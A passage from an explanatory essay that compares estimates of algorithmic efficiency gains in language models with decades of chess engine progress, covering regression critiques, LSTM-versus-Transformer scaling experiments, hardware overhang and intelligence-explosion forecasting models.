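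The estimate of the halving time is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, the shorter time gives a 100-million-fold gain and the longer one a gain of about 340-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts algorithmic progress at roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which is close to the same range expressed as an annual rate. Epoch AI reports that with updated data the range widens to 1.5 to 64 times a year.

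### Whitfill's criticism

The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 note on selection bias that this assumption could badly distort the result, because how much compute a developer chooses to use may depend on how good its algorithms are.

Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a test score, that better algorithms add 5 points a year, and that developers quadruple their compute every year. Scores then rise by about 11 points a year, 6 from compute and 5 from algorithms. A year of better algorithms raises scores as much as multiplying compute by about 3.2, since doing that twice multiplies compute by ten and adds 10 points.

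If developers with better algorithms economise on compute, small models will score surprisingly well, and the regression will underestimate what compute does. If those developers use more compute than their rivals, it will overestimate it. Either way, the error passes to algorithms:

| Points the regression credits to ten times the compute | Points a year left for algorithms | Apparent gain per year |
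|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| 10 (correct) | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

According to Epoch AI, Whitfill's correction could mean the true growth rate is as much as nine times slower. Ho, who wrote both Epoch AI's account and the original study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

There is now good evidence that developers differ in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression has a separate term for each major developer. The most efficient developer used compute about 60 times as efficiently as a typical small developer. Even after accounting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times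 as efficiently as models at the 10th.

Progress shared by all developers was a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods in the data, or roughly 3.5 times a year. This is close to the older estimate, which is mildly reassuring. But developer terms only remove the part of Whitfill's problem that comes from lasting differences between companies. A company may still decide how much compute to give each model based on how well its latest methods work.

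### Recent estimates, from 1.6 to 60 times a year

The 2024 regression covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, for example by rewarding a model for correct answers. To include gains from post-training, researchers have to measure test scores instead of loss, and most tests become too easy within a year or two.

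Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Their formula has the same shape as the Elo formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The model's capability corresponds to one player's rating and the test's difficulty to the other's, while s sets how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. Two models can then be compared on the same scale without having taken the same tests, just as two engines can be compared without having played each other.

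The conversion from capability to efficiency assumes that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k estimated at 0.168, compute efficiency rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The slope k is the weak point of this estimate. It plays the same role as the 99 Elo points per doubling that Erdil and colleagues used for Stockfish, but an error in k matters more, because halving k squares the estimated yearly gain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The estimated gain was 4 times a year using Llama 2 and 20 times using Llama 3.1, and the full range was 1 to 50. They had no explanation for the difference between the generations.

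*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures progress without using the slope. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The method takes a score on an index of ten tests and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through those models shows how fast the required compute fell. Across the different scores, the median fall was a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average gave almost 60.

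Each line is based on only two to eight models. At one score the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 a year, and at another by a factor of 30,000. The steeper line began with xAI's Grok 3. A week later Anthropic reached the same level with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, and a week of algorithmic progress can't explain that difference. Leaving out Grok 3 and one other compute-heavy model lowered the average yearly factor to 44 but did not change the median. Epoch AI gives a more extreme case, in which two models released about a month apart imply a gain of 5^12, or 244 million, a year.

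| Estimate | What it follows | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, one test, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on many tests, without distilled models | 6 (range 1–50) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, February 2026 | 10 (80% range 2–50) |
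| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

Most of these estimates measure different things. MIRI's is about catching up to a capability that someone has already demonstrated. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion care more about how much algorithmic progress improves the leading models when compute stays the same. A company that is catching up has help that the leader didn't have, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability and took 3 per cent as much compute to train.

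A distilled model's compute total doesn't count the training of the larger model it learned from, just as a handicap match with Stockfish 14 doesn't count the compute used to produce Leela's games. MIRI deliberately includes distilled models, arguing that anyone catching up will use whatever models exist. Ho and colleagues exclude the ones they can identify. Both choices are reasonable, but only excluding distilled models is much use for measuring progress at the frontier.

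MIRI's method also selects unusual models. If efficiency varies 41-fold among models from the same developer and period, the model that needs the least compute at each date will be far more efficient than the average. Mertens and colleagues found this effect in their own data. Shared progress was only 7.5-fold, but the smallest compute needed for a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

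Reasoning models also complicate the measurement, because they work through a problem at length before answering. MIRI counts only training compute but takes each model's score at its highest reasoning setting. Some of the apparent saving in training compute therefore comes from using more compute to run the model, as in Jones's experiments with Hex.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic made this point and added that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. The critic first attributed the high figures to Grok 3 and the other expensive model, but withdrew that claim after seeing the results without them. The critic expected the compute needed to reach one DeepSeek model's score to fall about 13-fold in a year, close to the 20-fold that MIRI's researcher expected.

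Estimates that agree may still be measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three with halving times between six and eight months: the 2024 regression, a guess by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and a calculation from the price of using open models. The last concerns the cost of running a model, which can fall without any saving in training.

At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. A gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and Epoch AI doubts that their designs differ by nearly that much. Epoch AI suggests that better data accounts for part of the gain. But in one large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older collections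 of web text were within a factor of three of one another. Distillation and text written by other models might add more. Improvements whose gains grow with compute could also be part of the explanation, but historical records can't easily reveal them because compute increased over the same years.

### Training old and new networks side by side

Gundlach and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to an exchange experiment by training old and new designs themselves, on the same text and with the same amount of tuning.

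The old design was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running summary forward. The new one was a modern version of the Transformer, which can look back at all the earlier text directly.

The first experiments were ablations, which replace one component of a modern system with an older version. They measured how much more compute a Transformer with 3.6 million weights needed to reach a loss of 5.3 with each older component.

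| Modern component | What it replaces | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each processing step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting the weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedule for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

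The gains from individual changes are small, and multiplying them overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold loss expected from the individual results. For the move from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the individual gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, while a direct comparison gave 7.9-fold.

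They explain this with a car analogy. The engine of a Model T would probably work worse in a modern car than it did in the original, because the other parts don't suit it. A test that swaps one part at a time therefore measures the poor fit as well as the quality of the old part. Stockfish's developers mostly avoid this problem by testing each change against the current version, so they measure improvements in the order they added them.

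For improvements they didn't test, they allowed generous factors of 3 for better data, about 1.6 for better ways of splitting up text, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total of about 76 at this scale, far below 22,000.

### The gain as a function of compute

The next experiment varied the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and plotted the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The 7.9 figure is the same measurement as the combined gain above.

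No single multiplier can describe this, so they define the gain as a function, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches it with C / f(C). Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss is a × C^(−p) for the old method and b × C^(−q) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows without limit. For example, let a and b both be 1, p be 0.06 and q be 0.09. The gain is then the cube root of C:

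| Avoidable loss | Compute for the old method | Compute for the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.66 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.29 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |

The two methods are equally good at the smallest scale, so a researcher who had only that much compute would see no reason to prefer the new one.

The example also reproduces the difference between Christiano's two matches. The new method needs a hundredth as much work to match the old one at 1 million units of work, but the old method needs a thousand times as much to match the new one at 1 million units. As with alpha-beta pruning, the ratios differ only because the two comparisons are made at different scales.

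Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The gain from switching to the Transformer therefore grows as about the 0.28th power of the LSTM's compute, so ten times the compute nearly doubles it. A Transformer with its components reverted to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. Changing how the weights are adjusted also made little difference. Of the changes they tested, only the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer clearly altered the exponent.

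### Extrapolating to 2023

In the fitted curves, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. That agrees fairly well with the 60 from the 2024 regression and the 20 to 50 that Sanderson and colleagues estimated at a similar scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the same team reports, based on a literature review and some small tests, that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

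Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as the budget of a leading model in 2023. They got a total gain of 3,360. In doublings, it breaks down like this:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

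The second change was in how developers divided compute between a larger network and more training text, which needed no new design. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the network and the amount of text should grow about equally. The two recipes perform almost equally well at the scale Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the older one wastes more compute as scale increases. The estimate assumes that developers followed these recipes, which is unclear for many models.

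The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in doublings. Better data or many small innovations might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000.

The total of 3,360 is far less certain than the measurements behind it. The LSTM results stop below 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The curves fit the data closely, but over that distance a small error in the difference between the exponents has a large effect. If the difference is 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The figure has also changed between versions of the study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives it as 6,930, and Epoch AI quoted more than 20,000 at 10^23 operations. The share from scale-dependent changes is more robust, and stayed above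 half in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

The gain also depends on which model has the 2023 compute budget. Using the published exponents for the LSTM and the older Transformer, the Transformer's gain is about 1,400 if the Transformer has that budget, which is close to the 1,300 implied by the first two rows of the table together. If the LSTM has that budget, the gain is only about 230.

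A better LSTM might narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. They tried adding a second layer to their LSTM, which made it worse. A standard precaution against memorising the training text also made it worse, so they left it out. Earlier studies disagree about whether a design can change the exponent. Several found little difference between designs, but one on speech recognition found, as Gundlach and colleagues did, that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

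Whether algorithms or hardware contributed more can even depend on the level of performance, as it did for Fritz and Stockfish 8. At 10^16 operations, the total gain from algorithms over the period may be only a factor of about 20. Gundlach and colleagues credit Moore's law, the regular improvement in computer chips, with a factor of 32 over ten years. At the scale of the leading models, algorithms contributed far more than hardware.

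### How the reference point changes the rate

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models. Relative to an LSTM, efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays twofold, because the mixture-of-experts design saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

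| Year | Training compute (start = 1) | Gain over an LSTM (start = 1) | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 4.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,160 | 11.5 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. The same models show exponential progress when each year's model is compared with an LSTM, and no progress when it is compared with an ordinary Transformer. Nobody in this example has invented anything since year 0, and the gain over the LSTM would stop rising if compute stopped growing.

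A regression with a term for date but none for scale, like the one from 2024, would attribute the rising gain to a steady flow of new algorithms. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method. They assume k never changes, and they had too little data to check whether compute requirements fall faster for large models than for small ones.

The same thing would happen in chess if programmers stopped improving their engines while computers kept getting faster. A tester who compared an engine that uses alpha-beta pruning with one that does a full search would report rapid algorithmic progress, even though neither engine had changed.

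## Judging which chess findings carry over to neural networks

Alpha-beta pruning and the Transformer both save a larger share of compute at larger scales, so in both fields the measured rate of progress depends on the scale at which algorithms are compared. Many predictions based on chess don't identify a shared property like this one.

Such a prediction has two premises. The first is that chess engines show some pattern. The second is that neural networks resemble chess engines in whatever produces the pattern. If both are true, we should expect the same pattern in neural networks. Experiments with engines can only support the first premise. Christiano defended the use of chess by saying he had seen no evidence that neural network research follows different rules, which treats the second premise as true until someone shows otherwise. That is a sensible starting point when nobody knows the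 cause of a pattern, but we know a fair amount about the causes of the main chess findings. Five features of the two fields are especially relevant:

| | Chess engines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Where the compute goes | Classical engines use it while playing | Developers use much of it on experiments and training |
| What a doubling of compute adds | Less each time: 303 Elo for Houdini 3 at 2,000 nodes per move, 68 at 8 million | A roughly constant amount on Epoch AI's index of capabilities |
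| Room for improvement | Perfect play is a limit, and top engines draw many of their games | Most tests become too easy within a year or two, but nobody knows of a limit on overall ability |
| How developers test ideas | Thousands of fast games | Training runs, often small ones whose results may not hold for large ones |
| The goal | To win at chess | Changes as developers take on new tasks |

### The percentage split

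Software supplied roughly a third to two thirds of the doublings in chess and similar programs, and about 38 per cent in the training of language models up to 2023. This split is harder to carry over than it looks, because each percentage also depends on how fast people bought more compute, which may have little to do with how fast software improves.

Hippke compared Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, released eight years apart, on processors in the same price range and found three doublings from hardware and five from software. Developers of the largest AI models have spent more and more on each training run, and their compute has grown about fourfold a year. If chess players had increased their compute at that rate, they would have gained 16 doublings from hardware over the eight years. With the same five doublings from software, software's share would have been 24 per cent instead of 63. In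 the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, compute has grown by between 38 and 145 per cent a year since 1990, so the split would differ between fields even if their software had improved at the same pace.

Rough estimates of the split between algorithms and hardware are also easy to get wrong. Before running his 2021 experiments, hippke predicted in the discussion of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that algorithms would account for about 70 per cent of 25 years of progress. He compared the 700 points that Stockfish had gained from software in eight years with 375 points from a 400-fold increase in compute, assuming 70 points per doubling. But a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, which at that rate would add about 600 points and reduce algorithms' share to 54 per cent.

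Progress in chess engines gives forecasters reason to doubt that either compute or software is a negligible source of progress in AI, but it can't establish what share of that progress comes from each. To predict what would happen if compute growth slowed, forecasters should estimate the growth of compute and of software efficiency separately, then estimate how much growth in software efficiency depends on growth in compute.

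### Hardware overhang

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke used the 100- to 1,000-fold gap to forecast that future algorithms would use today's computers that much more efficiently. He was concerned that an AI system might take enormous compute to build but little to run. Its owners could then run it on many ordinary machines, suddenly increasing the available intelligence.

The overhang in chess exists because an old computer can run a new engine that it could not have produced. The same is true of trained neural networks, often to a greater degree, since training takes so much more compute than a single use. But Hippke pointed out that a large network may not fit in an old computer's memory, and that future systems may need special chips. If they do, most existing computers couldn't run them, and the overhang would stay small until manufacturers had made enough of the new chips.

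An overhang in training would mean that today's chips could already produce far better networks if researchers knew how. We can't estimate the size of that gap from the chess figure, because it comes from an engine with no network to train. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on scale.

The question of whether new algorithms work on old hardware came up in an argument about AI forecasting. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) criticised forecasts that use the brain or evolution to estimate the compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, including a report by Ajeya Cotra. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later judged that Cotra's central estimate of AGI in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, but credited her report with recognising how much progress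 would come from scale.

Replying to Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman argued that forecasters should pay most attention to compute, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. He also believed that experiments like the chess ones tended to find that hardware played the larger role. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, instead concluded from hippke's work that a rapid fall in the price of compute doesn't show that hardware is the main cause of progress, because exponentially growing compute gives a fixed engine ever smaller gains in Elo.

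Shulman answered that "new algorithms also don't work well on old hardware". Steiner replied that Stockfish beats historical engines given the same resources, except on computers so old that they have too little memory to load it.

Steiner was right about chess. Stockfish beat Fruit 2.1 with less than a thousandth of the thinking time, running at about the speed of a 386 processor. The strongest point in Shulman's favour is that nobody has shown programmers could have written Stockfish on such a machine.

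In neural networks, how much an algorithm's benefit depends on scale varies from one algorithm to another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides advances in language models into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models of two sizes with different combinations of these techniques. The compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and only matched the older methods in the larger models. These results fit the theory, but the models were too small to show the benefit expected at large scale.

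By this classification, rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, support Steiner's view, while the Transformer, which Sanderson and colleagues credit with a gain of 20 to 50, supports Shulman's. Sanderson and colleagues also classify mixture-of-experts designs as compute-dependent, but Gundlach and colleagues assume they save the same proportion of compute at every scale, so the boundary between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances is still uncertain.

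Sanderson and colleagues asked whether governments could stop AI progress by restricting access to chips. They concluded that restrictions might slow it but would not prevent all gains from better algorithms. One of their examples is DeepSeek-V3, which its Chinese developer trained in 2.8 million processor hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more capable chips for a model with similar or worse results. Good methods can greatly reduce the compute a developer needs, but DeepSeek still needed a lot of it, and many of the methods came from an industry with growing access to chips.

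### Fifty times less compute than the leader

Christiano posted the Fritz result in the same discussion and said it mattered to him because forecasters worry that one project might use AI to do its research and quickly move far ahead of everyone else. In chess, the equivalent would be a 1995 team with 20 years of extra software progress, which could match the leader with a fiftieth of the compute. He added that hardware had still contributed more by this measure, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

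A 50-fold advantage is large but limited, since a competitor could match it by using 50 times as much compute. That figure describes what the advanced team needs for a tie, and with a full budget it could do better. If it used as much compute as the 1995 champion, it would have 5.6 more doublings than it needed to draw level. At 70 points each, they would put it about 395 points ahead, enough to score 91 per cent against the champion. Doublings were often worth more than 70 points at the speeds of the time, so the lead could have been larger.

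The same software advantage can therefore look like a modest saving if the team uses it to cut costs, or a crushing victory if the team uses it to play better. Forecasters should look at the saving to judge whether a small AI company could catch up with a large one. The victory is closer to what people fear from a leading company that automates its research.

The reference point also matters for neural networks, for much the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that language-model training has become more efficient by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models. Over a decade, the first rate gives a 58-fold gain and the second about 9,500-fold. Of the four chess findings, this one carries over best because researchers have directly observed its cause in neural networks.

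Another difficulty with neural networks is that older methods may be unable to match them with any amount of compute. This is rare in chess, where even a weak engine plays the same game as a strong one. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the discussion, asked whether alpha-beta search could match the Go program AlphaGo with a reasonable amount of extra compute, and whether chatbots like ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, could match the language model GPT-3 in the same way. If no amount of compute would let a scripted chatbot do what GPT-3 does, the compute-equivalent gain is infinite, and forecasters can't use it to predict the next advance.

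Mark Xu answered with a model in which each algorithm has a range of compute where adding more helps, and above that range returns fall steeply. New algorithms do about as well as old ones within the old range but keep improving beyond it, which Xu thought was one of their main advantages. Kosoy doubted that performance would rise smoothly with compute across such different algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments partly support Xu, because the gap between the old and new designs is smallest at small scale and grows with compute. But the older design kept improving in their tests, though more slowly, with no steep drop in returns.

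### Does exponential compute buy only linear progress?

The computer scientist Ed Felten used the shape of the chess performance curve to argue against the idea that AI would suddenly explode in ability. In a series of essays for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in early 2018, he showed that top chess engines had gained Elo points at a steady rate for more than 30 years, even though computers and algorithms had both improved exponentially.

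Felten considered what would happen if designing better machines were like playing chess, so that design skill rose with the logarithm of machine intelligence, I, as Elo rises with the logarithm of compute. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to log I, so I would grow roughly as t × log t, where t is time, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten admitted that nobody knows whether machine design works this way, but he thought it very plausible and left the burden of proof with those who expect an intelligence explosion.

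Some readers objected that Elo is only one possible scale. As Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), raising a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating gives another scale that yields exactly the same predictions about matches. A steady gain of 50 Elo points a year becomes exponential growth of 33 per cent a year on that scale. Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes at equal steps of 200 Elo points. Sami Liedes replied in the comments that a contest only ranks players, so any number for how good they are is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably true of chess, but said that other tasks had natural measures, such as the share of images a program gets wrong.

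We can test how much the choice of measure matters by trying different measures in Felten's model. On Thompson and colleagues' fitted line, the ratio between two chess players' expected scores grows as compute to the power of 0.6. In Jones's experiments with Hex, it grows as training compute to the power of 1.25.

| Design skill grows like | Rate at which intelligence increases | What happens to intelligence |
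|---|---|---|
| Elo in chess | log I | Grows as about t × log t |
| The score ratio in chess | I^0.6 | Grows as about t^2.5 |
| The score ratio in Hex | I^1.25 | Becomes infinite in a finite time |

Measuring chess progress on a different scale gives faster growth but still no explosion. Switching from chess to Hex reverses that conclusion, but the rapid improvement of Hex-playing networks doesn't mean that AI will explode. To argue that, we would need to know how much a more capable machine speeds up research, which no board-game rating measures.

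Felten also expected chess ratings to stop rising soon, because an engine that plays many of its games without a mistake can't be far below the highest possible Elo rating. Using Regan's research, he estimated that perfect play would rate around 3600 and AlphaZero perhaps 3500. At 50 points a year, engines would have reached the limit in two years.

An international master in correspondence chess replied that AlphaZero's results and new style of play seemed to refute the idea that engines were close to perfect. Later results support this view. On one rating list, Stockfish 13, from 2021, was more than 200 points above Stockfish 8, from 2016, and Stockfish 17 was stronger still. Chess strength must have a limit, but it was further away than Felten thought, at least on the scales that testers use.

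In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten applied the idea of a ceiling to tasks like image recognition. In his model, AI adds nothing until its error rate falls below the human rate, and after that it can at most eliminate the remaining errors. If people make mistakes in 5 per cent of cases and the AI's error rate halves every year, half of the possible benefit arrives within a year of the AI matching people, so the effect on any one task looks like a single step up.

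Progress tends to flatten near the ceiling on a task with a fixed goal and a clear maximum score. As one commenter pointed out, extending this to intelligence in general requires a reason to think that intelligence has a similar limit at a level that matters. Individual tests of neural networks also have maximum scores, but developers then move on to harder tests, so a flattening score on one test may be a poor guide to progress on the next.

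### How much does r near 0.8 tell us about AI research?

The estimate of returns to research, r, raises different problems because it reflects how people work on software as well as the software itself. For Stockfish, r was 0.825, or perhaps slightly above 1 with a different conversion from Elo to efficiency. It could have been low because chess is an old game that engines already play very well, so good ideas may be unusually scarce, and because extra tests can repeat work on the same few ideas.

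Neural networks appear to have more room for improvement, which would raise r. But testing an idea may require a large training run, because improvements found in small models don't always help large ones. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than the final training of its models. If extra researchers had to share a fixed supply of computers, they might add much less progress than in chess. One attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive, so we don't know whether r for AI research is above or below the chess figure.

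Cunningham and colleagues show where r fits into a larger calculation. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI increases the research effort that goes into better algorithms. The condition for acceleration is

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

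They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points to the index, and they assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e does the same. They take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. On these assumptions, progress accelerates if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

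Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point of capability actually raises productivity by 9 per cent. In early 2025, the effect of AI on productivity was not clearly above zero. Capability then rose by 16 points, and engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. A 9 per cent gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each extra point is growing.

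The chess estimates change the threshold without changing the answer:

| Value of r | Required gain in research effort per point |
|---|---|
| 0.825 (Stockfish, best fit) | 19% |
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 1.13 (Stockfish, 60-second conversion) | 14% |

The larger risk is that the estimate of r = 1 for AI research is too high. It was calculated by dividing one growth rate by another, and the same method gave 2.4 for Stockfish, whereas the full record gave 0.825. If the method exaggerates r for AI research by as much, the threshold would be about 45 per cent.

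An experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, also gives some direct evidence of how far AI systems can get as researchers. In July 2026, METR gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they can't settle the question, but they bear more directly on neural network research than Stockfish's record does.

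### When better algorithms need bigger computers

The calculation above assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues question this assumption in an appendix. Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually infer it from any gain in capability that compute doesn't explain. The simplest model is

C = A × T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If A doubles every year, C doubles every year even when T never changes.

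This model fails when improvements favour large scale, as the Transformer did, because no single value of A can then describe the gain. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of A and T is smaller. An algorithm now helps only to the extent that there is enough compute to use it. Suppose that T stays at 100 while researchers keep finding better algorithms:

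| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

In the second model, when compute T is 100, capability stops rising at T², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. If compute then rises to 1,000, capability jumps a hundredfold to 1 million, because developers can use some of the better algorithms they already have.

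Sometimes it is impossible to tell the two models apart using historical data. If A and T both start at 10 and grow tenfold in each period, the two models give the same capability in every period. A forecaster who fits the first model to that record will find steady algorithmic progress and expect it to continue after compute stops growing. If the second model is right, progress will stop when compute stops growing.

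Alpha-beta pruning behaves almost exactly like the limit in this model. Each extra ply multiplies the search by about 35 without pruning and by about 6 with it. Because 35 is nearly 6 squared, a pruned search of T positions is as good as a full search of about T². If programmers make no other improvement, the advantage grows only when they get a faster computer. Stockfish's programmers found other improvements, including some that work well at low speeds, so the second model is too pessimistic for chess as a whole.

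It may also be too pessimistic for neural networks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work better in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Software might then still improve rapidly on fixed compute, but past progress would be a poor guide to how fast, because researchers would be looking for different kinds of methods.

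Researchers could test this idea cheaply in chess. Nobody has organised a serious effort to build the best possible engine for a 1995 computer. If a team spent a year on such an engine and it played only slightly better than Stockfish on that machine, that would suggest small computers limit how well any engine can play. A large improvement would show that programmers had been neglecting small machines.

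An algorithm that runs well on a small computer may still have taken a large one to discover. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. The estimates of r all come from periods when hardware was improving, so they could be too high if hardware stops improving. Epoch AI also warns that the simple model of self-improvement counts only thinking as research. If experiments matter too, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources they need, the model overstates the case for an explosion.

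This caution applies to software progress without new hardware. It would matter much less if AI systems automated research while companies kept buying more chips, and Epoch AI considers accelerating growth likely in that case.

### A test for claims of the form "chess shows that AI will..."

Four questions are usually enough to find the weak point in such a claim:

1. What did the chess experiment keep the same? It might be the level of play, the amount of compute or the engine. The claim about AI should keep the same thing fixed.
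2. What caused the result in chess, and has anyone found that cause in neural networks?
3. Would the conclusion change with a different scale of performance or ten times as much compute?
4. Does the claim assume that compute and research effort will keep growing together, as they did when researchers collected the evidence?

Chess does not support the claim that AI will keep improving at its present rate if the supply of chips stops growing. That claim assumes better software can continue to supply its usual share of the improvement. The chess evidence for that share comes from comparing finished engines, but the claim is about finding new algorithms with a fixed supply of computers, so it fails the first question. It also fails the last, because Stockfish's developers tested their ideas on faster and faster machines throughout.
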